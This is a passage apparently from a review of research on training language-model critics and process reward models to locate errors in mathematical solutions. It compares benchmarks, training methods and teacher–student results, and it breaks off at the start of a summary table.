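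A high PRMBench score also doesn't mean that a model is good at choosing answers. Song and colleagues had seven process reward models each pick the best of eight solutions, and found almost no relation between how the models ranked on this task and how they ranked on PRMBench. Math-Shepherd's model had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven, 47.0, but picked a correct answer 74.3% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 65.5 and picked a correct answer 73.4% of the time. The models differed so little at picking answers that their order may be mostly noise, but there is no sign that the models better at finding errors were also better at picking answers.

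Other benchmarks cover different kinds of errors or different subjects. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes Socratic-PRMBench, which groups nearly 3,000 flawed solutions by six error patterns. It also describes tests that involve images or web browsing.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models judge the actions of AI agents that search the web, call software tools or deal with customers. Five models attempted 200 tasks each, producing 1,000 records with 8,509 steps. Two annotators labelled each step as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1), and agreed on 89.1% of them. After a mistake, any step that depends on it also counts as −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration that yields nothing useful, which has no equivalent in a ProcessBench solution.

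| Model | Accuracy on all steps | Accuracy on the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 40.7% |

Extra reasoning helped Qwen3-8B, but GPT-5.2's thinking version scored 57.5%, below the chat version's 71.0%. Both Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Qwen3 model marked too many steps as helpful, so the leniency seen in earlier models persists. First-error accuracy is a plain percentage over all records, so a model that never reported an error would get credit for every record without one, whereas error-location F1 would give it 0.

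The annotators could consult labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which might have favoured models that judge similarly. To check for this, Fan and colleagues had other annotators relabel 100 records without that help. The new labels matched the old ones on 84% of steps, so any bias is probably small. These results don't measure how well the same models would find errors in mathematics.

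### A correct verdict with a false reason

Yang and colleagues illustrate their trained critic with a problem about four consecutive positive even integers whose sum is a perfect square. The task is to find the smallest possible sum. The solution calls the first integer x, so the sum is 4x + 12, and sets this equal to y². Its second step rewrites the equation as

4x = (y − 2)(y + 2) − 8

and concludes that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4.

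The critic rejects this conclusion as "too strong". It sets y = 2k, derives x = k² − 3, and infers that y only has to be even. It marks step 2 as the first error.

But the conclusion is true. In the problem, x is even, and x = k² − 3 is even only when k is odd. Then k − 1 and k + 1 are both even, so y − 2 = 2(k − 1) and y + 2 = 2(k + 1) are both divisible by 4. The smallest case is k = 3, which gives y = 6, x = 6 and 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36. The critic did not use the condition that x is even, so its weaker condition also allows k = 2, which gives a sum of odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

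An annotator following the ProcessBench rules could still reasonably mark the step as an error for missing justification. The solution doesn't explain why both factors must be divisible by 4, and the equation alone doesn't establish this without the fact that x is even. The critic's objection, however, is that the claim itself is wrong.

The figure marks part of the solution as erroneous and presents the critique as a success, but it doesn't show the human label. If the label is step 2, as the figure implies, the critique would get full marks in any test that scores the verdict and the full reward in Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted the step, so it would get no marks or reward, although it correctly said that both numbers are divisible by 4.

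### Scoring more than the verdict

Human ratings in *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggest how often a critique with the right verdict is still a bad critique. People rated critiques from Lin and colleagues' benchmark. The verdict was right in 81.3% of them, but the raters considered almost a third of those, or 26.0% of the total, low in quality. Oddly, they rated critiques with a wrong verdict as high in quality more often (78%) than those with a right one (68%). The raters may have valued usefulness over accuracy, or the ratings may be unreliable, so 26.0% is at best a rough estimate.

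RealCritic asks a model to critique a solution and write a corrected version, then scores the critique only by whether the new final answer is correct. The benchmark has 2,093 solutions to questions from eight datasets, five of them mathematical. Half of the solutions are correct, so a model that changes nothing scores about 50%. Scoring the correction can expose a false reason in the critique if that reason affects the answer. In the even-integers problem, a model that relied on the critic's weaker condition might answer 16 instead of 36.

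o1-mini scored 65.6% on these solutions by other models, compared with 57.2% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 55.1% for GPT-4o. When the six models tested critiqued their own solutions, only o1-mini improved on average, by 3.3 points. The other five lost 1.8 to 5.1 points, partly because they changed correct answers to wrong ones.

The scores reflect problem solving as well as critique, because a model can ignore the given solution and work out the answer itself. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this. Four of the six models would have done better by ignoring the solution. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, for example, answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on its own, but only 58.7% after critiquing another model's solution. A model may therefore score low because the flawed solution misled it, or score high with little help from its critique.

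Grading the explanation directly would avoid this confusion, but it requires a trustworthy grader. GPT-4 compares critiques with one another on the test sets for Shepherd (352 items) and Auto-J (232 items). This comparison takes the reasons into account, but it relies on GPT-4 to detect when they are false. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* uses one benchmark whose full task includes explaining and correcting the first error, but the paper scores only the error's location, to keep the results comparable with ProcessBench. The model that checks critiques in DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest to grading the reasons, but its developers built it to provide a training reward.

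## Experiments that train critics to find errors in mathematics

Researchers have trained open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters to locate errors in mathematical solutions better than much larger models that are only prompted to do so. Several depend on a strong teacher and human step labels for training, but one of the most accurate, from September 2026, uses neither. DeepCritic, by Yang and colleagues, combines imitation with reinforcement learning, and its scores after each stage show roughly how much each adds.

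### Two looks at every step

Yang and colleagues started with human-labelled solutions from PRM800K. When they asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to check a whole solution at once, it wrote very brief comments. So they asked it to check one step at a time, giving it the problem and the full solution each time, and stopped at the first wrong step.

Many of the comments still only repeated the solution's own calculation, and a check done that way can easily repeat the same mistake. The second look guards against this by using another method or critiquing the first comment. Yang and colleagues sampled 16 second looks per step and picked one at random from those that agreed with the human label. If any step had no second look that agreed, they dropped the whole solution.

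This filter is easy to pass, because the teacher only has to be right at least once in 16 tries at each step. A teacher that flipped a coin would fail on only one step in 65,536 on average. The filter guarantees that the judgements are right, but the reasons given for them may still be wrong.

The model was told to merge the two critiques into one that read as if it had been written in one go, with pauses and reflective phrases. The student therefore trains on examples in which a critic doubts itself and always reaches the right judgement. The examples don't show that a human label was used to choose the second critique.

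In the retained data, the teacher misjudged 565 of 4,100 wrong steps (13.8%) and 738 of 23,706 right ones (3.1%) on its first look. These rates are lower than its real error rates, because the filter was most likely to remove the steps that were hardest for the teacher. Suppose the first look misses 30 of 100 wrong steps. If second looks correct 15 of those and the solutions containing the other 15 are dropped, the retained data contain 85 wrong steps, of which 15 were misjudged at first. The miss rate in the retained data is then 18%, well below the real rate of 30%.

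Each critique in the training set stops at the first wrong step, so the 4,100 wrong steps mean that about nine in ten of the roughly 4,500 critiques are of flawed solutions. The critic overturns its first judgement in only about 5% of the step comments.

### What each stage adds

The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first learned to imitate these critiques. During reinforcement learning, it then wrote eight critiques of each solution and received a reward for each correct verdict. Yang and colleagues ran this stage in two versions, one with 40,700 human-labelled solutions from PRM800K and one with 14,200 solutions that they labelled by Monte Carlo sampling.

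They tested the critics on the four parts of ProcessBench, the PRM800K test set and part of MR-GSM8K, a collection of labelled solutions to grade-school problems. The table shows results averaged over these six sets, with error-location F1 in the last column.

| Critic | First error found in flawed solutions | Correct solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 21.9% | 83.9% | 34.1 |
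| After imitation | 40.6% | 82.3% | 54.1 |
| After reinforcement learning, automatic labels | 53.4% | 78.5% | 63.5 |
| After reinforcement learning, human labels | 56.9% | 81.9% | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 87.7% | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.3% | 87.2% | 63.4 |

Imitation raised F1 by 20 points, and reinforcement learning with human labels raised it by another 13. Almost all of the improvement came from finding more errors. The student already accepted most correct solutions before training, and this barely changed, even though most of the solutions in its training data were flawed.

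Human labels gave a better critic than automatic ones, but the labels may not explain all of the difference, because the human-labelled set was nearly three times as large and its solutions came from different solvers. The two critics scored almost the same on MR-GSM8K, at 77.3 and 77.2. On the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH, the critic trained on automatic labels accepted only 64.3% of correct solutions, compared with 75.1% when it had been trained only by imitation. The critic trained on human labels accepted 71.0%. This fits the tendency of Monte Carlo labels to mark correct steps as wrong on hard problems.

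The automatic version also relies on human labels, since it starts from the same imitation stage, whose critiques were chosen using PRM800K. The recipe is still untested without any human step labels.

Yang and colleagues didn't train a student on the first looks alone, so it's unclear whether the second look helped or whether any 4,500 long, label-checked critiques would have done as well. They also didn't try reinforcement learning without the imitation stage, so it's unclear how much that stage contributed. And because the reward depends only on the verdict, some of the 13 points may come from critiques like the one in the even-integers example, which blames a plausible step but gives a false reason.

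### Whether the written reasons help

A process reward model learns from labels alone. If the only aim is to detect errors, written critiques are worthwhile only if the explanations improve detection. *Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do, using a larger student model than most, Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

Zheng, Lou and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the teacher and had correct final answers but no labels for individual steps. If a solution's answer was wrong, they kept a critique only if it flagged a step and a revision starting from that step reached the right answer. If the answer was right, the critique had to accept every step. The teacher could retry a limited number of times. The trained student then critiqued its own solutions under the same rules, and GPT-4-Turbo took over when the student kept failing. The team trained a fresh copy of Llama on both sets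 of critiques. They argue that the retries allow a student to exceed its teacher, because the student can learn to do on the first try what the teacher managed only after several.

People checked 100 critiques of wrong solutions from each dataset, and 86% of the GSM8K critiques and 85% of the MATH critiques identified both the first error and the reason for it. About one in seven was faulty, even though all of them had led to correct revisions.

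To see what the explanations contributed, the team trained two more students on the same judgements without them. One gave a judgement for each step, and the other gave a single verdict on the whole solution. The table gives each student's precision and recall at rejecting wrong solutions. These metrics don't measure whether the student correctly identified the step containing the error.

| What the student learned to write | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | MATH500 precision | MATH500 recall |
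|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 95.5 | 28.9 | 84.4 | 39.0 |
| A judgement per step | 67.9 | 22.8 | 80.2 | 35.9 |
| Comments and judgements | 53.3 | 58.2 | 66.1 | 73.7 |

Writing comments roughly doubled the share of wrong solutions caught, but it also made the critic reject more correct ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the solver is wrong. Each student judged its own solutions. The full Critic-CoT model solved 91.7% of GSM8K problems, and its verdicts were right 92.3% of the time, hardly better than accepting every solution. On MATH500, a sample of 500 competition problems, it solved 57.6%, and its verdicts were right 72.2% of the time, clearly better than accepting every solution. The three students wrote somewhat different solutions, so they were not all tested on exactly the same ones.

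Gao and colleagues found that explanations help only if they are accurate enough. When their teacher model, GPT-4-turbo, judged steps without seeing the labels, it agreed with the labels on 85.1% of GSM8K steps but only 59.7% of MATH steps. Some labels came from Monte Carlo sampling, so not every disagreement was the model's error. Because of the disagreements, they gave GPT-4-turbo the labels before training their 7-billion-parameter scorer on its explanations.

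The scorer was tested on 20,000 answers to GSM8K problems. Without any critique training, it correctly classified 85.9% of them as right or wrong. Training it first on critiques that GPT-4-turbo wrote without labels raised accuracy only to 86.2%, while critiques written with the labels raised it to 88.1%.

Labels didn't make up for a weak teacher, though. When each scorer had to pick the best of 256 solutions to a GSM8K problem, the results depended on who had written the explanations:

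| Training before the scoring stage | Correct answers picked |
|---|---|
| None | 86.2% |
| Critiques by GPT-4-turbo | 87.3% |
| Critiques by Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 87.5% |
| Critiques by Mistral-7B-Instruct | 85.4% |
| Worked solutions by GPT-4 | 85.8% |

All three teachers saw the labels, yet Mistral's explanations made results worse. The last row is a control, and it suggests that exposure to more of GPT-4's mathematics does not alone explain why the critiques helped the scorer. But the differences are small, and a gain of 1.1 points on 1,319 problems could easily be noise. GPT-4-turbo's critiques also did better on MATH500, with 37.4% against 35.9% for no extra training and 36.2% for worked solutions.

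This pipeline uses the explanations only for training, and the finished scorer doesn't write any. Gao and colleagues also tested the written critic directly, and it was less accurate than the scorer on the 20,000 answers (82.8% against 88.0%). It sometimes labeled a step wrong and the solution right, or the reverse.

### Reasoning models as critics

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in the last row of the DeepCritic results, learned to reason by imitating long solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It had no special training as a critic, but its average F1 of 63.4 was higher than GPT-4o's and almost the same as that of DeepCritic trained on automatic labels.

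DeepCritic with human labels beat the reasoning model by 3.7 points when each wrote a single critique, but by only 0.6 points (70.5 to 69.9) when each took a majority vote over eight critiques. With voting, each scored higher on three of the six test sets. The reasoning model's single critiques seem to be unreliable in a way that voting largely fixes.

*Process Reward Models That Think* examines how reasoning models fail as critics. Changing a few words in the prompt could move a model's F1 by three or four points. Some critiques had no readable verdict because the model had solved the problem itself instead of checking the solution. Others looped, or hit the length limit while the model was still reconsidering. Most of the accurate critiques from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B were under 3,000 tokens, while many of the inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000.

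The team responded by training four reasoning models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to imitate only 1,000 critiques written by QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model. They selected critiques that had the right format, weren't too long, and agreed with PRM800K's human labels on every step. They called the resulting models ThinkPRM. Training the largest took four and a half hours on a single processor.

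All four models improved at locating errors on the olympiad parts of ProcessBench, the smallest by more than 70 points of F1. That model, with 1.5 billion parameters, most likely learned to go through the steps, stop, and state a verdict that a program can read, since a thousand examples can't have taught it enough mathematics to explain the gain. Consistent with this, the share of unreadable verdicts fell sharply for every model except the largest.

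Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, provide a test of this explanation. They had a separate model read each critique and report which step it blamed, so critics lost fewer points for bad formatting. The results on ProcessBench look quite different:

| Critic | Critique training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | none | 67.5 |
| DeepCritic-7B | 4,500 critiques, then human-labelled verdicts | 65.6 |
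| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | none | 68.8 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 1,000 critiques | 63.3 |
| RefCritic-R1-14B | 10,000 critiques, then verdicts and revisions | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | none | 49.7 |
| RefCritic-Qwen-14B | 10,000 critiques, then verdicts and revisions | 68.0 |

The untrained 7B reasoning model now beats DeepCritic, mainly because its own score rose. In Yang and colleagues' earlier tests on the same four sets, DeepCritic averaged about 66 and the reasoning model about 61. ThinkPRM-14B does worse than the untrained model it was built from. The new results come from one team testing its competitors, and ThinkPRM may have scored lower because its prompt differed from the one it was trained with. Still, the results show that a critic's lead over a reasoning model can depend on how the verdict is read.

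RefCritic's own gains are larger and harder to attribute to format, because every critic in the table went through the same reader. Its teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Tang, Xiang and colleagues kept about 10,000 of the teacher's critiques that had the correct verdict on the whole solution and did not risk giving away the answer, and trained two 14-billion-parameter students on them. They then used reinforcement learning, at first with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. Later, a critic that correctly rejected a solution also earned a reward equal to the share of eight revisions that reached the known answer. Training never used step labels.

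The team added the second reward because imitation had produced shallow critiques that reached the right verdict by poor reasoning. Judging by the team's own figures, the verdicts weren't impressive either. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, imitation raised the Qwen student's verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the solver got only 14.4% of these problems right, so a critic that rejected every solution would have scored about 86%. During reinforcement learning, this student's critiques grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, and its final performance matched that of the 14B reasoning model that had never been trained on critiques.

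### Rewarding only the verdict on the final answer

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, removed the teacher as well. In their method, TIPS, the critic thinks through a solution, marks each step 1 or 0, and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right, and the step marks don't affect it. They trained the critic on 3,200 solutions to problems from MATH, labelled only by whether the final answer was correct.

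The idea came from watching a model judge final answers. In one example, the problem is to evaluate 0 raised to an enormous power. The solution applies the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1, and so answers 1. When asked to assess this, the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct recognized that the rule was true but the solution had swapped the base and the exponent. It needed to find that mistake to judge the answer wrong, so rewarding correct verdicts should reinforce careful checking of steps.

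Training raised the ProcessBench F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the reasoning version of the same model, from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and Claude-4.7-Opus scored 79.3 when prompted without this training. Only o1-mini scored higher in this comparison, at 87.9.

Fan, Cong and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let D be whether the final answer is correct, Y the true step labels, R the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts to reason, and Z the reasoning it writes. If the final verdict is wrong with probability P, then

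I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(P) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the amount of information the reasoning contains about the step labels. The right side combines the model's initial uncertainty about the outcome, the uncertainty that corresponds to its error rate, and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. Suppose both outcomes are equally likely at first (1 bit), the verdict is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels determine the outcome (0 bits). Then the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the step labels.

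The inequality is correct, but its right side can never exceed 1 bit because D is a yes-or-no fact. One bit is only enough to specify whether the solution contains an error. Identifying the first wrong step among eight equally likely ones takes 3 more bits. A model could satisfy the bound by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without locating the error.

That shortcut does seem to occur. When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, its verdicts on final answers improved quickly, but its F1 on ProcessBench peaked early and then fell. A version of the model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures. Written reasoning was also essential. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to give its labels without reasoning first, one pass through the data raised its F1 by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it could reason.

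TIPS's success is surprising because process reward models have trouble learning from this kind of label. Fan, Cong and colleagues retrained two earlier methods that learn step scores from final answers, using the same 4B model and 197,000 solutions, and neither scored above 45.3. Those methods output scores without any written reasoning. A critic that reasons in words can apparently learn from much weaker labels.

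TIPS also avoids the problem that Monte Carlo labels get worse as the completer gets better. In a preliminary experiment, *Athena* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the completer, and more than 98% of steps were labeled correct because a reasoning model often recovers from earlier mistakes. The same problem is likely to affect any pipeline that relies on such labels, including DeepCritic's automatic version and StepWiser.

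The explanations are less reliable than the scores. Two annotators with doctoral-level training read the feedback that the TIPS version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave on 60 ProcessBench solutions. The model located the first error correctly in 47 solutions and also explained it correctly in 38 of those.

### Whether learning to solve problems is enough

If reasoning models are already decent critics, ordinary training on problem solving might eventually make critique training unnecessary. Fan, Cong and colleagues compared several models on critique and problem solving, using the 2026 AIME for the latter.

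| Model | AIME 2026 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.3% | 63.8 |
| with reinforcement learning on solving problems | 55.8% | 62.8 |
| with TIPS | 53.3% | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.0% | 60.3 |
| with TIPS | 80.8% | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 86.7% | 80.3 |

They take the second row as evidence that better problem solving doesn't produce the gains of TIPS. The second row is a weak control, because the extra training hardly improved problem solving. The AIME score rose by 2.5 points, and the score on another competition fell by 3.1.

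Without critic training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking was a slightly worse critic than Qwen3-4B-Instruct, even though it is far better at solving problems. It did worst on grade-school problems, where its F1 was 52.1, compared with 70.1 on MATH. It can solve most AIME problems, so it is good enough at mathematics to check grade-school solutions. It was probably failing at something else, such as following the output format or deciding how strict to be. After TIPS, its F1 on the grade-school problems was 89.5.

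General reasoning training therefore produces critics without any critique data, and sometimes very good ones, such as the 30B model. How well these models perform as critics in a test is less predictable. Training on a few thousand labelled solutions made a 4B model a better critic than a 30B model from the same family, which suggests that much of the effect of critique training on reasoning models is to make them consistently use an ability they already have.

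## Whether trained critics catch errors their teachers miss

Trained critics can catch errors their teachers miss. In the best-documented case, DeepCritic, a 7-billion-parameter model, found at least 29% of the errors that its 72-billion-parameter teacher missed in the same tests. Imitation alone only made the student as good as its teacher at finding errors. Further training on labels put it ahead.

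### What would count as evidence

Suppose a teacher and its student each find the first error in 55 of the same 100 flawed solutions. The student may have caught none of the 45 errors the teacher missed, or all of them. If the student instead finds 65, at least 10 of those must be errors the teacher missed.

Suppose the teacher finds the first error in a share T of flawed solutions, and the student finds it in a share S. The share in which only the student finds it is at least S − T and at most the smaller of S and 1 − T. If the student scores below its teacher, the lower bound is zero, but the student may still catch some errors that the teacher misses.

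The bound is conservative, but it avoids a problem with counting the overlap directly. A critic that samples its text finds different errors on different runs, so two runs of the same teacher would each catch some errors that the other missed, even though S − T would be close to zero.

F1 can't replace S and T because it also depends on accuracy on correct solutions. For example, a teacher that finds 55% of errors and accepts 70% of correct solutions has an F1 of 61.6. A student that finds only 50% of errors but accepts 95% of correct solutions has a higher F1, 65.5.

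### The bound applied to DeepCritic

Yang and colleagues report the two accuracies separately. The teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, has an average F1 of 54.6 with one critique per solution. The student scores 54.1 after imitation and 67.1 after reinforcement learning with human labels. The table shows how often each found the first error in flawed solutions, and its last two columns give the lower bound in percentage points.

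| Test set | Flawed solutions | Teacher | Student after imitation | Student after reinforcement learning | Bound after imitation | Bound after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-GSM8K | 725 | 59.7% | 55.3% | 66.2% | 0 | 6.5 |
| PRM800K | 2,078 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 49.6% | 4.0 | 18.6 |
| ProcessBench, GSM8K | 207 | 57.5% | 43.5% | 60.9% | 0 | 3.4 |
| ProcessBench, MATH | 594 | 36.2% | 47.0% | 64.3% | 10.8 | 28.1 |
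| ProcessBench, OlympiadBench | 661 | 26.9% | 32.8% | 52.3% | 5.9 | 25.4 |
| ProcessBench, Omni-MATH | 759 | 28.1% | 30.2% | 48.0% | 2.1 | 19.9 |

After reinforcement learning, the bound is positive on all six sets and totals about 925 of the roughly 3,200 solutions in which the teacher missed the error. If the two models' misses were unrelated, the student would have caught about 1,700 of these errors. Some errors are hard for any model, so the misses probably overlap more than they would by chance, and the true number is likely between 925 and 1,700. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the bound is only seven solutions, which could be luck.

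The student also raised more false alarms. It accepted 81.9% of correct solutions on average, compared with 92.6% for the teacher, and a critic that objects to more solutions will find more errors. But random objections would explain very little of the gain. To produce the observed difference in false alarms on OlympiadBench, the student would have to object to about 23% of the solutions that the teacher passed. If it picked a random step in each of these, and solutions had ten steps, the share of errors found would rise by less than 2 points, whereas the actual gain was 25.4 points. On MR-GSM8K, the student found more errors than the teacher without raising more false alarms.

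The teacher may still have detected some of these errors but been too lenient to report them. Yang and colleagues didn't test the teacher with instructions to be stricter.

The comparison may also understate the teacher's ability in another way. The teacher reviewed each step twice when it wrote the training data, but it reviewed the whole solution only once in the test. More attempts probably wouldn't be enough for it to catch up with the student. In the original ProcessBench results, a majority vote over eight of the teacher's critiques averaged 61.2, while a single critique from the finished student averages about 66 on the same four sets. But the prompts differed, and voting is not the same as reviewing a step again. A fairer test would let the teacher review each step twice, without using labels to choose the result.

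The student gained most of its advantage over the teacher during reinforcement learning, which followed imitation and used no more of the teacher's text. After imitation alone, the student found 40.6% of errors on average, against 39.9% for the teacher, and it raised more false alarms. The version trained on automatic labels also found more errors than the teacher on five of the six sets.

### How a student can pass its teacher

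A student that copies its teacher perfectly also copies its mistakes. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) works this out for small neural networks that learn from a flawed teacher. If y is the truth, t the teacher's output and s the student's, then for squared errors

(y − s)² = (y − t)² + (t − s)² + 2(y − t)(t − s).

With perfect imitation, s = t and the student's error equals the teacher's. For the student to do better, the last term has to be negative enough, which requires the student to depart from the teacher in the direction of the truth. If the truth is 10, the teacher's estimate is 8 and the student's is 8.5, the student's squared error is 4 + 0.25 − 2 = 2.25, compared with the teacher's 4. The same reasoning applies to critiques, even though they aren't numbers, so something has to push the student's departures from its teacher toward the truth.

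Labels can help a trained critic catch errors its teacher misses by removing the teacher's mistakes from the training data. *Process Reward Models That Think* used label-checked critiques from QwQ-32B-Preview. A 14-billion-parameter student trained on them located errors in solutions to olympiad problems better than QwQ did, even after QwQ had been trained on the same critiques. Part of QwQ's disadvantage came from formatting problems that the training didn't fix.

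Checking the data can also make up for a less capable teacher. *SAFE* (2026) trains verifiers for questions that require several facts, and checks the teacher's examples against a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The main experiments used gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, but verifiers taught by the smaller gpt-oss-20b still did better than the models' checks of their own work.

Multiple attempts also let a teacher supply better critiques than it usually writes on a first try. Critic-CoT uses retries, and Rahman and colleagues use majority votes.

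A reference solution helps in a different way, by letting the teacher compare two solutions instead of solving the problem itself. *Critique to Verify* (2025) uses reference solutions to get critiques from a small model, avoiding the cost of a powerful closed one. But *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble finding the first wrong step even when given a correct solution. Reference solutions often take a different route from the attempt under review, so the study also had a model rewrite the reference to follow the flawed attempt as closely as possible.

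Using several teachers can catch more errors if they miss different ones. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) gave reviewers material containing 150 known errors. One review from each of two different models found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common, for a total of 85. Two reviews of the same kind found 64 in total. If the two models' misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 96 together, so the second model helped, but less than an independent reviewer would have.

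DeepCritic's second stage and the RefCritic training of Tang, Xiang and colleagues use external rewards, which require no text from a teacher. Training on these rewards is not distillation, because the student learns from its own attempts.

The other routes still count as distillation, since the student imitates text that a teacher wrote, but they differ in what information the teacher must already have. Filtering with human step labels adds information that the teacher lacks. A reference solution does too, and the teacher can then be the student's own base model with that solution in its prompt. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, call this self-distillation.

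### Critics trained without a stronger teacher

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, used reference solutions to improve Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which was also DeepCritic's teacher. Their method, SCRIT, started with 452,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Seven models attempted them, and the team kept only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution. This gave 665,000 solutions to critique, half of them correct.

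For each solution, Qwen saw a reference, which was another solution to the same problem that had reached the right answer. It first described the concepts and likely pitfalls in the reference, then critiqued the original solution step by step until it found an error, and finally wrote a correction. Qwen then checked the correction without seeing the reference, and the team kept the critique if Qwen found no error. About half passed, from 92% for grade-school problems to 27% for olympiad ones. The team trained Qwen on 170,000 of these critiques and left out the references, so that it had to learn to critique without them.

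Training raised the model's average F1 from 37.8 to 45.0 on PRM800K and ProcessBench. F1 rose by 11.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.9 on PRM800K. These scores are not comparable with DeepCritic's, because the model could be off by one step in locating an error but also had to write a successful correction. The study doesn't give separate accuracies on flawed and correct solutions, so the overlap bound can't be calculated.

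Most of the improvement came from the reference. When the team trained Qwen on critiques it had written without a reference, its F1 levelled off at about 38.7, barely above where it started. Planting errors in correct solutions and critiquing those didn't work well either, because the model kept planting simple arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables. Having the model check its own corrections also helped. In a smaller run with 10,000 examples, removing this check lowered F1 from 40.2 to 37.2.

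That check can still pass a wrong correction, because the model may make the same conceptual error when it writes the correction and when it checks it. Comparing the correction with the known answer would catch some of these cases, but SCRIT's filter relies on the model's own judgement.

Wu and Raghunathan applied a similar idea to Qwen3-8B. They showed the model a reference solution and trained a copy without the reference to give the same feedback. Fine-tuning the copy on this feedback did not make its critiques more helpful to a solver revising its work. On-policy distillation did, by having the student write its own critique and training it to bring its probabilities for each token closer to those of the model with the reference. They attribute the difference to the fact that a student trained only on its teacher's text meets unfamiliar situations once its own critique departs from that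 text. They also rewarded correct verdicts, so the method uses known answers as well as imitation.

The trained verifier was much better at rejecting wrong solutions. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the proportion of accepted solutions that were correct was three to five times higher for the trained one. Wu and Raghunathan also give examples of flawed solutions that the untrained verifier accepts and the trained one rejects. These are evidence that a student catches errors its base model misses, but we can't tell from a few chosen examples how often this happens.

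Gadetsky and colleagues trained an unsupervised process reward model, starting from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without reference solutions, known answers or step labels. To score a guess at the first error, they write "+" after each earlier step and "−" after the guessed step, then compute the probability the language model assigns to these marks. In the algebra example, suppose the model assigns "+" a probability of 0.9 after steps 1 and 2, and 0.4 after step 3, which leaves 0.6 for "−". The guess that step 3 is the first error then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486. If "+" has a probability of 0.8 after step 4, "no error" gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.259, so step 3 is the better guess.

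They then score about 13 solutions together, so the language model sees the earlier solutions and their guessed marks when it judges each one. This improves the judgements but creates a loophole, because calling every solution correct, or the first step of every solution wrong, makes the marks look consistent. The team penalises batches in which more than about three quarters of the guesses follow these two patterns. They use reinforcement learning to train a process reward model to guess error positions that get high joint scores. Once trained, the model judges one solution at a time.

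Gadetsky and colleagues compared it with the original language model scoring each solution separately in the same way:

| ProcessBench set | Errors found before | Errors found after | Correct solutions accepted before | Correct solutions accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37% | 44% | 75% | 89% |
| MATH | 33% | 41% | 61% | 72% |
| OlympiadBench | 22% | 35% | 46% | 55% |
| Omni-MATH | 19% | 34% | 44% | 48% |

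The lower bound is 7 to 15 percentage points, and a greater tendency to flag steps can't explain it because false alarms also fell. But the baseline was weak because the language model had to judge each step without writing any reasons. The trained model's average F1 is about 48. In the RefCritic comparison, the same Qwen model scored 49.7 when it simply wrote a critique, although the prompts differed. The method may therefore have recovered an ability the model already had when it could reason in words. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their model may locate errors less well than the best supervised models.

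The method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* beat a supervised process reward model trained in the same setting by 9.2%, but a Qwen model with much more step supervision did best overall.

### Teacher and student scores compared

The table gives average F1 scores for teachers and their students. Only scores in the same row are comparable. In the last two rows, the teacher's score is the student model's own score before training and without extra help.

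| Study | Teacher | Student | Added information | Teacher's F1 | Student's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
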